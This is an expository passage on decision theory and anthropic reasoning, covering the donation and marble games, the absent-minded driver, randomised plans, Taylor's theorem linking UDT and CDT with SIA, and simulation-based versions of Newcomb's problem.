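### What the non-deciders believe

Half the time, a given person is not a decider. She then puts heads at 90 percent and hopes that whoever is deciding says nay, because a yea would be worth 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. Averaging this with the decider's $910 gives $550, the value of the yea plan before the toss. The marble game works the same way. Somebody with a red marble values a unanimous yes at −$45.60, and the average of that and +$5.60 is −$20. One commenter on the donation game imagined a group member, Charlie, who argues for yea in the planning meeting. The commenter concluded that Charlie's mistake is to count the occasions when he will be a decider and forget the others.

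Another commenter pointed out that nine of the ten people always guess the coin correctly if they go by their own status. On tails, the nine deciders are right and the one non-decider is wrong, while on heads, the nine non-deciders are right and the one decider is wrong. Each decider is right to think tails more likely, but this belief can't help the group choose, because its deciders hold it whichever way the coin lands.

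Suppose an outsider is in charge of the decision, and she opens one door at random and learns whether the person behind it is a decider. If so, she should choose yea, which is worth $910 on average, and if not, she should choose nay. With this policy she brings in an average of $805. If the ten could talk to each other after the toss, they would count the deciders and bring in an average of $850, the mean of $1,000 and $700. Without communication, the most they can average is $700.

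### Keeping the plan

The simplest advice is to do what the group agreed. It brings in $150 more per game than switching to yea, and the case for it is even stronger in a more extreme game. Suppose there are a million people and a coin that lands tails once in a thousand tosses. On tails they are all deciders, and on heads only one is. Anyone who learns she is a decider should be about 99.9 percent sure of tails, yet a group whose deciders always bet on tails would lose 999 games in a thousand.

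It is less clear what mistake a decider is making if she wants to switch. One commenter compared her to someone who has arranged to meet a friend at a pizzeria and notices a better-looking one two blocks away, but goes to the agreed one because she would rather eat together than apart. This is a good reason not to switch alone, but in the argument for yea all the deciders switch together. Two friends who had both noticed the better pizzeria and could count on each other to think alike would go there.

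The remaining argument for keeping the plan is that her reasoning also determines what happens when somebody else is the decider. She knows she is not in one of those cases, but a UDT agent counts them anyway, just as it counts the branch where the coin fell the other way in counterfactual mugging. Someone who thinks she should leave out cases she knows she is not in will want a different explanation of why yea is wrong.

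### A ninth of the result each

Several commenters thought that the argument for yea counts something twice. One of them proposed to count a group decider's answer as a ninth as important as a sole decider's, much as Bostrom divided the responsibility in the green rooms. Then

yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110,

nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140,

and she says nay. These are the ex ante values of $550 and $700 divided by five, the average number of deciders, as the proof for the green rooms requires.

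Another commenter objected that $110 does not look right. It is wrong as a forecast of the total donation, because a decider should expect $910 to reach the charity if all the deciders say yea. But $110 would be a decider's expected share if the rules were changed so that the experimenter split the donation equally among the deciders, who each passed their part on to the charity. Under these rules, a decider expects to hand over $110 if they all say yea and $140 if they all say nay. Before the toss, each of the ten people expects to hand over $55 under yea or $70 under nay, which adds up to $550 or $700 for the group.

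The donation game also shows more clearly than the green rooms that the divisor has to be the number of people whose answers are linked. Copies in green rooms are indistinguishable, so dividing by the number of observers in the same state of mind gives the same result as dividing by the number who take part in the decision. The nine deciders are different people with different memories, and each knows who she is. Nobody else is in her exact state of mind, so dividing by the number of people who are would mean dividing by one, which would leave the value at $910 and give her the wrong answer.

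### "I am a decider" and "someone is a decider"

The pseudonymous Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, locates the error in the choice of event. His example is the marble game, and the same reasoning applies to the donation. "I am a decider" is true nine times in ten on tails and once in ten on heads, so it raises the probability of tails to 90 percent. "Someone is a decider" is true whatever the coin does, so it leaves the probability at

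1 × 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2.

A decider always gives the joint answer, whoever she is. Ape in the coat concludes that the relevant probability for that answer is 1/2, which makes yea worth $550 again.

He adds a side bet to show that one person can need both probabilities. Each player guesses how the coin landed, winning $10 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. A decider should guess tails, for an expected gain of $8, and still say nay to the joint question. Using 90 percent for both decisions would lose money for the charity, and using 50 percent for both would give up the expected gain from the side bet.

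His rule still uses some evidence. Suppose two people each draw one of two marbles. One marble is certainly green, and the other is green if a coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. Someone who draws red knows that the coin landed tails, and so does anyone who learns only that somebody drew red. Someone who draws green assigns heads a probability of 2/3, but learning only that somebody drew green leaves the probability at 1/2, because somebody was bound to draw green.

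When all the deciders receive the same message, the rule gives the same answer that the planners reach, because conditioning on "someone is a decider" removes only worlds in which the choice of plan makes no difference. In the donation game someone is always a decider, so this conditioning removes no worlds.

Using the weaker fact needs a defense, because a decider knows that *she* is a decider, which implies that someone is, and people ordinarily reason from the most specific thing they know. Neal, whose essay on the marble game comes up below, accuses Ape in the coat of abandoning standard probability theory. Ape in the coat denies this and says that the formal theory allows one problem to be described with two probability spaces. That is true, but the theory doesn't determine which one a decider should use.

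The pseudonymous dadadarren (2024) presses this point in *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, complaining that one should use the correct probability to evaluate a bet, not look at the bet to find the correct probability. In the comments, Ape in the coat replied that both models exist before anyone offers a bet, and that the bet only determines which is relevant. Dadadarren then asked what Ape in the coat would do if he had drawn green and learnt that everybody else had said yes. Ape in the coat answered that he would then be the only decider, and would use 90 percent and say yes. But the others' answers still count as much as his, though he can no longer assume that they would change with his own. The choice between the two probabilities therefore seems to depend on whether the decisions are linked, not just on the two events.

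### An agreement that belongs to the group

According to dadadarren, a participant's probability really is 90 percent, and she should base all her own decisions on it. The plan stays the same because it is an agreement among all the participants, not her own decision, and they reach it by reasoning as an impartial outsider would. An outsider can't refer to any of the participants as "I", so she learns only that some participant drew green, which she already knew would happen.

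He thinks the paradox conflates two problems. The first is an outsider's bet that pays $12 if the mostly green bucket is in use and costs $52 if it is not. She should refuse it, and hearing that somebody drew green gives her no reason to reconsider. The second is a participant's own bet, which pays $1 or costs $3 on the same conditions. She should refuse it before she draws and accept it once she has drawn green. Neither problem contains a contradiction. The paradox appears when somebody starts with the outsider's refusal and ends with the participant's acceptance, treating the participant's prediction that everyone will do as she does as an instruction for everyone to do it.

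In the donation game, this means that the group should base its agreement on the $550 and $700 figures. Someone who knows she is a decider correctly expects the charity to get $910 if all the deciders say yea, but this gives the group no reason to change the agreement. Dadadarren keeps causal decision theory and ordinary probability and doesn't need to split the result into shares.

A reader asked where the impartial perspective comes from, since the participants make all the decisions and no outsider can overrule them. The reader also imagined an outsider who asks whether a particular person, described down to the red shirt and the bruise on the right thumb, has drawn green. If the answer is yes, the outsider should make the group take the bet. This is a serious problem for dadadarren's account, because the outsider reaches 90 percent without using "I". The outsider corresponds to the woman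 who opens one door in the donation game. The probability depends on whether somebody picked the person out independently of her being a decider, and an outsider can do that as well as a participant can.

Dadadarren's distinction between a plan for everyone and a choice for oneself still holds despite the objection. Another reader said that he had no good way to tell which perspective to apply to which problem. Dadadarren answers that the impartial perspective applies to strategies that prescribe what all participants do, and one's own perspective to a choice that takes the others' actions as given.

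All four accounts recommend a pledge to say nay, and they recommend keeping it for as long as the deciders act as a group.

| Account | Yea | Nay | What is wrong with the argument for yea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the plan** | $550 | $700 | It drops the cases in which somebody else decides |
| **Divide the result** | $110 | $140 | It credits each of nine deciders with the whole donation |
| **Someone is a decider** | $550 | $700 | It uses the probability for one particular person |
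| **Group agreement** | $550 | $700 | It treats one person's reasoning as a new plan for everyone |

### If the deciders may not think alike

The comparison between $910 and $700 assumes that the other deciders will give the same answer as she does. For copies, this was part of the set-up. Ten people with the same information and aim might well reach the same answer, but Hofstadter's twenty friends all had the same letter and split fourteen to six. One commenter on the donation game replied that if the deciders' answers are perfectly correlated, it is an anthropic problem whatever its name, because such problems were always about finding which other decisions are correlated with one's own. On this view, Psy-Kosh's game keeps the relevant feature of copying, correlated decisions, even though it has no copies.

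A calculation in the same comments shows how much depends on the assumption. Let *P* be the chance that, on tails, the other eight deciders all say yea if she does, and let *Q* be the chance that, on tails, they all say nay if she does. Yea is worth 10 + 900*P* dollars, and nay is worth 70 + 630*Q* dollars. If the deciders will certainly think alike, *P* and *Q* are both 1, and the two answers are worth the familiar $910 and $700.

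If her answer has no bearing on theirs, *P* and *Q* cannot both be 1, because the other eight cannot be both certain to say yea and certain to say nay. If she expects them to keep the pledge, yea is worth $10 and nay $700. If she expects them to break it, yea is worth $910 and nay $70. A causal reasoner therefore never compares $910 for yea with $700 for nay. If she thinks each of the others will say yea with the same independent probability, she should say yea only when that probability is above about 71 percent.

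Radford Neal, in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, also removes the conflict in the marble game by dropping the assumption that people in the same situation must act alike. The deciders can still get a poor result without that assumption. If each expects the others to say yea, each does best to say yea too, so their expectations prove correct and the charity gets $550 on average. Dadadarren accepts the parallel outcome in the marble game and sees no inconsistency, because it is unsurprising if players who have stopped coordinating do worse.

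The pledge is more stable in the donation game than in the marble game. In the marble game, one person's yes changes nothing when everyone else is going to refuse, so she has no reason of her own to keep her word. In the donation game, a decider who breaks the pledge alone costs the charity an expected $690. The plan holds even if the ten aren't alike, as long as they trust one another to keep to it.

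## Bets where each copy should randomise, and the absent-minded driver

Deciders whose answers may differ can also leave their answers to chance, and in some bets this earns more than any fixed answer. Neal works out the arithmetic for the marble game in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*. On the usual terms, a unanimous yes gains the group $12 if eighteen people hold green marbles and loses it $52 if only two do. Suppose each holder says yes with probability *p*, using her own chance device. The bet goes ahead with probability *p*¹⁸ if there are eighteen holders and *p*² if there are two, so before the draw the plan is worth

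*V*(*p*) = 1/2 × 12*p*¹⁸ − 1/2 × 52*p*² = 6*p*¹⁸ − 26*p*²

dollars. This is zero when *p* is 0 and negative for every other *p*. Chance doesn't help in the original bet, and the group should simply refuse.

A woman who has drawn green sees the bet differently. Her yes matters only if all the other holders say yes too, so like the causal reasoner in the green rooms she expects it to gain the group

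0.9 × 12*p*¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52*p* = 10.8*p*¹⁷ − 5.2*p*

dollars. The slope of the plan's value is

*V*′(*p*) = 108*p*¹⁷ − 52*p*,

which is exactly ten times her gain, and ten is the expected number of green marbles. The reason is simple. If all twenty people raise *p* by a tiny amount, the value of the plan changes by the sum of what their separate changes contribute. Each person has a 1/2 chance of drawing green, and only then does her change matter, so the sum is 20 × 1/2 times one holder's gain. When a holder asks whether she should say yes, her answer also tells her whether the group would do better with a slightly higher *p*.

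| Chance that each holder says yes | Value of the plan | One holder's gain from yes |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $0 | $0 |
| **0.9553** | −$21.09 | $0 |
| **1** | −$20 | +$5.60 |

All three plans in the table are Nash equilibria. Universal refusal and universal acceptance are stable for the same reasons as in the green rooms. Neal concludes that people who agreed to refuse have no reason to change their minds, even if they think some others might. The equilibrium at 0.9553 is the worst plan available, because *V* reaches its minimum there.

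One reader disagreed about universal acceptance and thought a holder should say no even if she is sure the others will say yes, since a charity that receives the winnings loses money whenever the players coordinate on yes. Neal answered by calculating the charity's average result. It loses $20 if all twenty people say yes, and $22.80 if one always says no and the other nineteen always say yes. The lone refuser can stop the bet only when she holds a green marble, and she is nine times as likely to hold one when the bet would have made money. The reader accepted this.

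Her calculation is still a poor guide to what would happen if everyone changed. At *p* = 1, each holder expects to cost the group $5.60 by refusing. Multiplying that by ten gives a loss of $56 if all ten refuse, but they would actually save the group $20. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats this kind of calculation as a first-order approximation, a straight line drawn along the slope at the current plan, and notes that it can give unreasonable payoffs for plans far from the current one.

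### Bets that reward private randomisation

Neal then reverses the payoffs, so that a unanimous yes wins $3 for every red marble and loses $1 for every green one. Always saying yes is now worth +$20, but the group can do better by randomising. Saying yes with probability *p* is worth 26*p*² − 6*p*¹⁸, which peaks at $21.09 when *p* = 0.9553.

The improvement comes from the fact that eighteen holders are more likely than two to include someone who refuses. At this *p*, two holders both say yes about 91 percent of the time, while eighteen all do so only about 44 percent of the time. The group wants the bet to go ahead when there are two holders and to fail when there are eighteen, so a small chance of refusal blocks the bad bet much more often than the good one, without any holder having to know how many there are.

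Copies can follow this plan if each has a private source of randomness. Without one, they all give the same answer and can't earn more than $20. Neal takes the example as a reason not to assume that people in the same situation always act alike. He also doubts that identical computer programs are a useful model, since the only reason to run a deterministic program twice on the same input would be to guard against hardware errors.

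A holder who expects the others to follow the best plan is indifferent between yes and no, because the slope of *V* is zero at its highest point. She has no reason to leave the plan or to keep to it, which Neal calls "somewhat disappointing". A commenter who favours CDT added that she is indifferent only if she trusts the others to use 0.9553. If she thinks they say yes a little less often, she should say yes for certain, and if a little more often, she should say no. These responses push the group back towards the best plan, but in the original bet they push it away from 0.9553, towards everyone refusing or everyone accepting.

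People who can tell themselves apart can earn more than copies in the reversed bet. Suppose they agree that one of them, say Alice, will always say no and the rest will always say yes. The bet goes ahead only if Alice draws red, so the plan is worth 1/2 × 18/20 × $52 − 1/2 × 2/20 × $12 = $22.80. This beats the best randomised plan by $1.71. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is typical of games in which all players receive the same payoff. Apart from degenerate cases, if players who must all use the same strategy reach a local optimum that involves randomising, they could do better by jointly switching to strategies that aren't all the same, which copies who can't tell themselves apart have no way to do.

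### Whether Neal changed the problem

In the comments on Neal's essay, Ape in the coat objected that Neal had solved a different and more convenient problem. Randomising works in the reversed bet because a single no cancels the bet, and two people are more likely than eighteen to all say yes. Ape in the coat suggested letting one yes suffice and claimed that this small change would make the method fail.

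It doesn't. Jessica Taylor, whose theorem about such plans comes up below, pointed out that if each holder says yes 1 percent of the time, at least one yes is far more likely among eighteen holders than between two. With the original payoffs, the plan is now worth

6 × [1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁸] − 26 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²]

dollars, which is highest at a *p* of about 0.045 and comes to about $1.09. So a bet that the group should refuse under the unanimity rule becomes worth taking, occasionally, when one yes is enough. The numbers match those of the reversed bet because the two games are mirror images. The bet now goes ahead unless everyone says no, and each holder should say no with probability 0.9553.

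Ape in the coat admitted the mistake but kept the main objection, arguing that the ten or twenty people had time to coordinate, that Neal had added the assumption that their answers were independent, and that the fine Yudkowsky suggested for conflicting answers would make randomising unattractive. Neal replied that the fine was not part of the basic problem. Ape in the coat is right about the fine in the reversed bet, where charging the whole group $5.60 is enough to make "always say yes" the best plan. In the original bet, the fine gives a holder even more reason to refuse when she expects the others to refuse.

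Ape in the coat and Neal also disagreed about what the puzzle was. Ape in the coat thought it was about which probability people should use when deciding what to do. Neal thought the 90 percent was beyond dispute and that the puzzle was whether people would abandon their agreement after seeing a green marble. He argued that there is no puzzle if the rules forbid them to change their minds.

Neal accepts that a holder should want everyone to take the bet. He thinks that if she could cheat by forcing the others to accept, and had no moral objection, she should do it and expect to gain the group $5.60. Whether the planners would agree depends on how many people could cheat. If only Alice can, and she does so whenever she draws green, the group gains an average of $2.80 per game, so the planners should approve. If every holder can and does, the bet always goes ahead and the group loses an average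 of $20. Neal's analysis therefore removes the conflict for someone whose choice is independent of the others', but not for people who know that they will all reason alike.

### The absent-minded driver

A single forgetful person can face the same problem as a group of copies. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second intersection. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, and if he misses both exits he must spend the night in a motel. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

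| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Exit at the first intersection** | 0 |
| **Exit at the second intersection** | 4 |
| **Never exit** | 1 |

If he plans to exit whenever he sees an intersection, he gets 0, and if he plans never to exit, he gets 1. No fixed instruction takes him home. But he can toss a coin at each intersection. If he continues with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

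*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, so he should exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection. His expected payoff is then 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives him 1.25.

The driver has to randomise afresh at each intersection. If he tossed a coin once beforehand and followed one fixed instruction from then on, his expected payoff would only be an average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following earlier work by Isbell, that randomising can beat every fixed plan only when the same situation may occur more than once in a single run. If each situation occurs at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen there, so some fixed act is at least as good as any mixture. The driver's expected payoff contains *p*² because he may pass two intersections, and the expected payoff in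 Neal's bet contains *p*¹⁸ because up to eighteen people may follow the same instruction.

When the driver reaches an intersection, he may want to change his plan. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided never to exit. He knows he will pass both intersections, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either, and exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection, where exiting is the worst thing he can do. He has learnt nothing since leaving the bar, because he always knew he would reach an intersection.

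The same thing happens if he can randomise. Under the best plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three. With expected visits of 1 and 2/3, SIA gives him a probability of 3/5 of being at the first intersection and 2/5 of being at the second. His best choice now depends on whether changing his mind would also change what he does later.

Suppose he thinks it would. If he adopts a new probability *p* of continuing, he values it at

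3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. He now wants to exit twice as often as he planned. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, and it is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19. His mistake resembles that of a green-room copy who combines EDT with SIA. The later intersection enters his calculation once as somewhere he may already be, and again as somewhere his new rule will apply if he is still at the earlier one.

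Suppose he thinks he controls only his present act and expects to follow the original plan at any other intersection. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. A driver who reaches the second intersection under the plan expects 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 too. He is therefore indifferent and can keep to the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the modified multiself approach, and it amounts to CDT combined with SIA.

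His gain from continuing follows the same rule as in the marble game. For any plan *p*, SIA gives the first intersection probability 1/(1 + *p*) and the second *p*/(1 + *p*). Continuing gains 4 − 3*p* at the first and loses 3 at the second, so he expects to gain

(4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*).

The numerator is the slope of *V* and the denominator is the expected number of intersections he will reach. In the marble game that number was always ten. Here it depends on *p*, but for any given plan the sign of the gain still shows whether he should raise or lower *p*.

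*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) responds to replies by several game theorists in the same journal issue, and reports that most of their proposals lead to exiting with probability 1/3, by different routes. Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that a driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is, so any coordination between intersections has to happen in the bar. Lipman's driver expects to follow any new plan from now on, which leads to exiting with probability 5/9. Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. Their game has the expected equilibrium, in which each exits with probability 1/3, but also one in which a particular agent always exits and the other always continues. The payoff in the second equilibrium is 4 if the agent who continues acts first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The real driver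 can't achieve this because he can't tell his two selves apart.

Aumann, Hart and Perry thought it would take wizardry for the driver to control what he does at another intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it is equally mysterious for him to treat a change of mind as a single event that has no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances later. This is the disagreement between CDT and EDT, though neither side uses those terms. Piccione and Rubinstein had said in their original paper that committing to the best plan in advance was obviously right. After the replies, they still did not know how to resolve the paradox for a driver already on the road.

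### Why the best plan is always stable

Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proves the relation between the best plan and the individual's calculation in a setting that includes both the driver and counterfactual mugging. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same result for forgetful decision-makers. In Taylor's setting, an environment moves from one state to another until it reaches a final state with a payoff. At each step the agent receives an observation and acts, remembering nothing from earlier steps. Her policy gives the probability of each act for each observation. Taylor assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

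For a given policy, let *F*(*s*) be the expected number of visits to state *s*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected payoff if the agent takes act *a* on one visit to *s* and follows the policy at every other step. When she sees observation *o*, SIA gives each state *s* that produces *o* the probability *F*(*s*)/*D*, where *D* is the sum of *F* over all such states. A causal reasoner then values act *a* at

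Σ [*F*(*s*)/*D*] × *Q*(*s*, *a*).

A policy is consistent with CDT and SIA if every act it uses has the highest value by this measure, given that the agent expects to follow the policy elsewhere. Taylor proved that every policy with the highest ex ante value passes this test.

To see why, suppose a policy fails it. On seeing *o*, the agent sometimes takes act *a*, although act *b* has a higher value. Move a small probability ε from *a* to *b*. Each visit to a state that looks like *o* contributes ε × [*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)] to the change in the ex ante value, so the total change is about

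ε × Σ *F*(*s*) × [*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

This is ε × *D* times the gain the causal reasoner sees in switching from *a* to *b*, so it is positive. The approximation leaves out runs in which the new act replaces the old one on two or more visits, but their effect is of order ε² and becomes negligible as ε shrinks. The small change therefore raises the ex ante value, so the original policy was not the best.

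In counterfactual mugging, the theorem applies if the predictor makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent and telling the copy that the coin fell heads. An agent who hears "heads" is then equally likely to be the real one after heads or the copy after tails. Paying loses $100 in the first case and brings in $10,000 in the second, so a causal reasoner expects to gain $4,950 by paying, which is also the ex ante value. Her reason to pay no longer depends on caring about a branch she knows she is not in, because she can't tell whether the coin fell heads or tails.

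### Stable plans that are far from the best

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, as universal acceptance in the marble game shows. Changing the driver's payoffs gives a more striking counterexample. Suppose he gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for never exiting. He should never exit. But if he expects to exit wherever he is, he knows that he is at the first intersection, and that if he continued, he would exit at the next one and get 0. So he exits and gets 1, and by CDT and SIA he has made no mistake.

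The value of continuing with probability *p* is now 1 − *p* + 2*p*², and a driver at an intersection expects to gain (4*p* − 1)/(1 + *p*) by continuing rather than exiting. This gain is negative when *p* is below 1/4 and positive when it is above. Always exiting and always continuing are both stable, with payoffs of 1 and 2. A third equilibrium is at *p* = 1/4, where he is indifferent, but it is worth 0.875, less than any other value of *p* gives.

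Emmons and colleagues find the same pattern in a team of two self-driving taxis. Two large groups, one going home and one going to work, each need both taxis. If each taxi tosses a fair coin to choose a group, neither can improve the result by changing its own behaviour, even though a fair coin is the worst probability they could share. In the other direction, Emmons and colleagues prove that if a group with a common payoff uses a shared strategy that no small shared change can improve, then no member can improve the result alone by a change of any size.

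An agent who reasons about one decision at a time therefore checks only whether a small change to his plan would improve it, and can settle on a plan that is not the best. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to search for plans by computer, since finding the best plan is too hard in large problems. The plans consistent with CDT and SIA are exactly those that pass the usual first-order test for a maximum. In one example, a driver with three intersections gets 10 for exiting at the third, 1 for never exiting and 0 otherwise. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his plan is worth 10*p*² − 9*p*³, which peaks at about 1.83 when *p* = 20/27. But the slope is also zero at *p* = 0. A driver who expects always to exit gains nothing by continuing once, because he would then exit at the second intersection, so he has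 no reason to change his plan.

Tewolde and colleagues compared search methods on 61 problems, including some about testing AI agents that can't tell a simulation from real use. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. Regret matching instead gives each act a probability in proportion to how much better the agent would have done by taking it in earlier rounds. Regret matching usually reached a stable plan much faster, often by orders of magnitude. The plans it found were at least as good, though neither method is guaranteed to find the best one.

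In some games, reasoning at the moment of decision leads to the same strategies as committing beforehand. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) proves that when a proposer faces an absent-minded respondent, the same pairs of strategies are stable whichever way the respondent reasons. She can then work out her best plan without deciding what to believe about how much time has passed.

### Evidential reasoning with SSA

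An evidential reasoner expects her choice to hold at both intersections, so she can avoid the driver's poor equilibrium, but only if she uses the right beliefs. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld argues that every ex ante optimal policy is also consistent with EDT and SSA, if the reference class contains only observers who see the same thing.

This version of SSA divides the ordinary probability of each complete course of events, such as "continue, then exit", equally among the occasions on which the agent makes the observation. An evidential reasoner assumes that she acts in the same way on all of these occasions, so the payoff is the same whichever one is present. Adding up the occasions therefore cancels the division and leaves the ordinary probability of each course of events times its payoff. The total is the ex ante value, apart from a constant factor and the omission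 of courses of events in which the observation never occurs. Her choice on seeing *o* can't affect those courses of events.

For the driver, the calculation again gives 4*p* − 3*p*², so he exits with probability 1/3. If the payoffs are 1, 0 and 2 instead, he continues. He has to compare mixtures as well as certain acts, because in the original problem the better certain act, continuing, is worth only 1.

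SSA also removes a puzzle about the game's value. Grove and Halpern pointed out that a driver who uses SIA values the game at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an intersection, even though he was certain to reach one. He would therefore consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the game while in the bar, but refuse it on the road. A driver who uses SSA values the game at 4/3 in both places.

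A drawback of this approach is that it gives the driver a strange belief about his own randomising device. Under the best plan, SSA gives him a 2/3 chance of being at the first intersection, and half of this comes from the case where he exits there. So he thinks that if this is the first intersection, he has a 1/2 chance of exiting, even though he has set the device to 1/3. Yet if a passenger tells him that it is the first, he returns to 1/3, because he would hear this exactly once however the device came out. Sleeping Beauty's beliefs are just as odd under this version of SSA. She gives heads a probability of 2/3 supposing it is Monday, but only 1/2 once she learns that it is.

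He also cannot swap the belief rules between the decision theories. A causal driver who uses SSA and expects to follow the best plan thinks that continuing gains him 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3, so he wants to continue for certain. He settles on continuing with a probability of about 74 percent, which is worth about 1.316 instead of the best plan's 1.333. When a reader asked whether splitting the probabilities and adding them back together had any significance, Oesterheld answered that it served only to give EDT beliefs about where the agent is, and that mathematically he thought it was "nonsense".

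EDT with SSA coordinates copies who see the same thing, but not those who see different things. Suppose a woman puts a key in the left or right drawer, forgets which, and later opens one of them. She gets $2 if she chose right both times, $1 if she chose left both times, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to choose left on the other occasion, left is her best choice on this one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that CDT with SIA and EDT with this form of SSA accept the same plans when no situation can recur, so both allow her to choose left both times and get only $1.

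Forgetting is not the reason she loses the other dollar. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that a lone player who faces no chance events and never meets the same situation twice can get her highest possible payoff with a fixed plan, whatever she forgets. She only has to choose the plan as a whole, as the later version of UDT does.

### Extending the result to predictors and imperfect copies

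Taylor's theorem covers a predictor who runs an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the same idea extends when the link is looser. They start with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal reasoner normally takes both, because her choice can't change what is in the boxes. But if she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she is a simulation run by the predictor, she takes only the opaque box, expecting to gain 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 over taking both.

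Suppose instead that the predictor is right only 75 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues model him as tossing a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and follows her choice. The structure is the same as in Sleeping Beauty, since the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails. With SIA she gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, so her expected gain from taking one box is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Beforehand, the expected payoff is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. The difference of $499,000, divided by the expected 1.5 choices, again equals the gain she calculates.

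A less tidy example involves twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a prisoner's dilemma after robbing a bank. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

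*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora is therefore similar to her but less decisive. The same formula would hold if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. With six simulations in total and one real Dorothea, SIA would give her a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

The ex ante value is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)², which peaks at about 2.19 when she cooperates about 88 percent of the time. This plan is consistent with CDT under her new beliefs, but so are always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, and cooperating 36 percent of the time, which is the worst plan of all at about 1.68. Like the original theorem, the extension shows that the best plan is consistent with CDT but does not rule out worse ones.

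An exact simulation model exists only if the dependence can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues show that a series of simulation models can approximate any continuous dependence, and that the models' best plans approach those of the real problem. If the dependence is also differentiable, the agent does not need simulations. She can instead give more weight to being in a position where behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues call this rule "Generalised Generalised Thirding", and prove that every ex ante optimal policy is consistent with CDT under it.

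These are harder to accept as beliefs. Dorothea has to reason as if she were probably a simulation in her sister's head, even though nobody may be simulating her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to behave as she does, whatever it is made of. That is plausible for a perfect prediction, but less so for a twin who is only similar. Their rule avoids one of DiGiovanni's objections to choosing beliefs to suit a bet, because it requires the beliefs to be independent of the payoffs. But the beliefs still depend on the policy the agent expects to follow, and several sets of weights may fit the same problem.

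The method can also fail if the dependence can jump, as with a predictor who reacts only when a probability crosses a threshold. In at least one such problem, CDT rejects the single best policy under every reasonable set of beliefs. To be reasonable in this sense, the agent must give some probability to being each exact copy of herself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur. Cooper and colleagues also show that they can't drop the assumption of private randomisation, which requires two decision-makers' chance devices to give independent results even when their policies are known.

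## Two copies who must choose differently

Copies who can tell themselves apart can act differently without randomizing, but they must agree on who does what. In 2010, Dai found a game with this problem that his own updateless decision theory seemed to lose. An experimenter copies an agent, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

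One reader immediately solved the game by pairing 1 with A and 2 with B and trusting his copy to do the same. Dai replied that he wanted to know whether an agent could find the solution just by considering the link between its own decision and its copy's.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls the link between the choices of copies running the same program a logical connection. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this link is enough for the copies to know that their answers will match. In Dai's game, the copies see different numbers, so they can't tell from running the same program whether their answers will match.

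### Choosing the best act for one's own number

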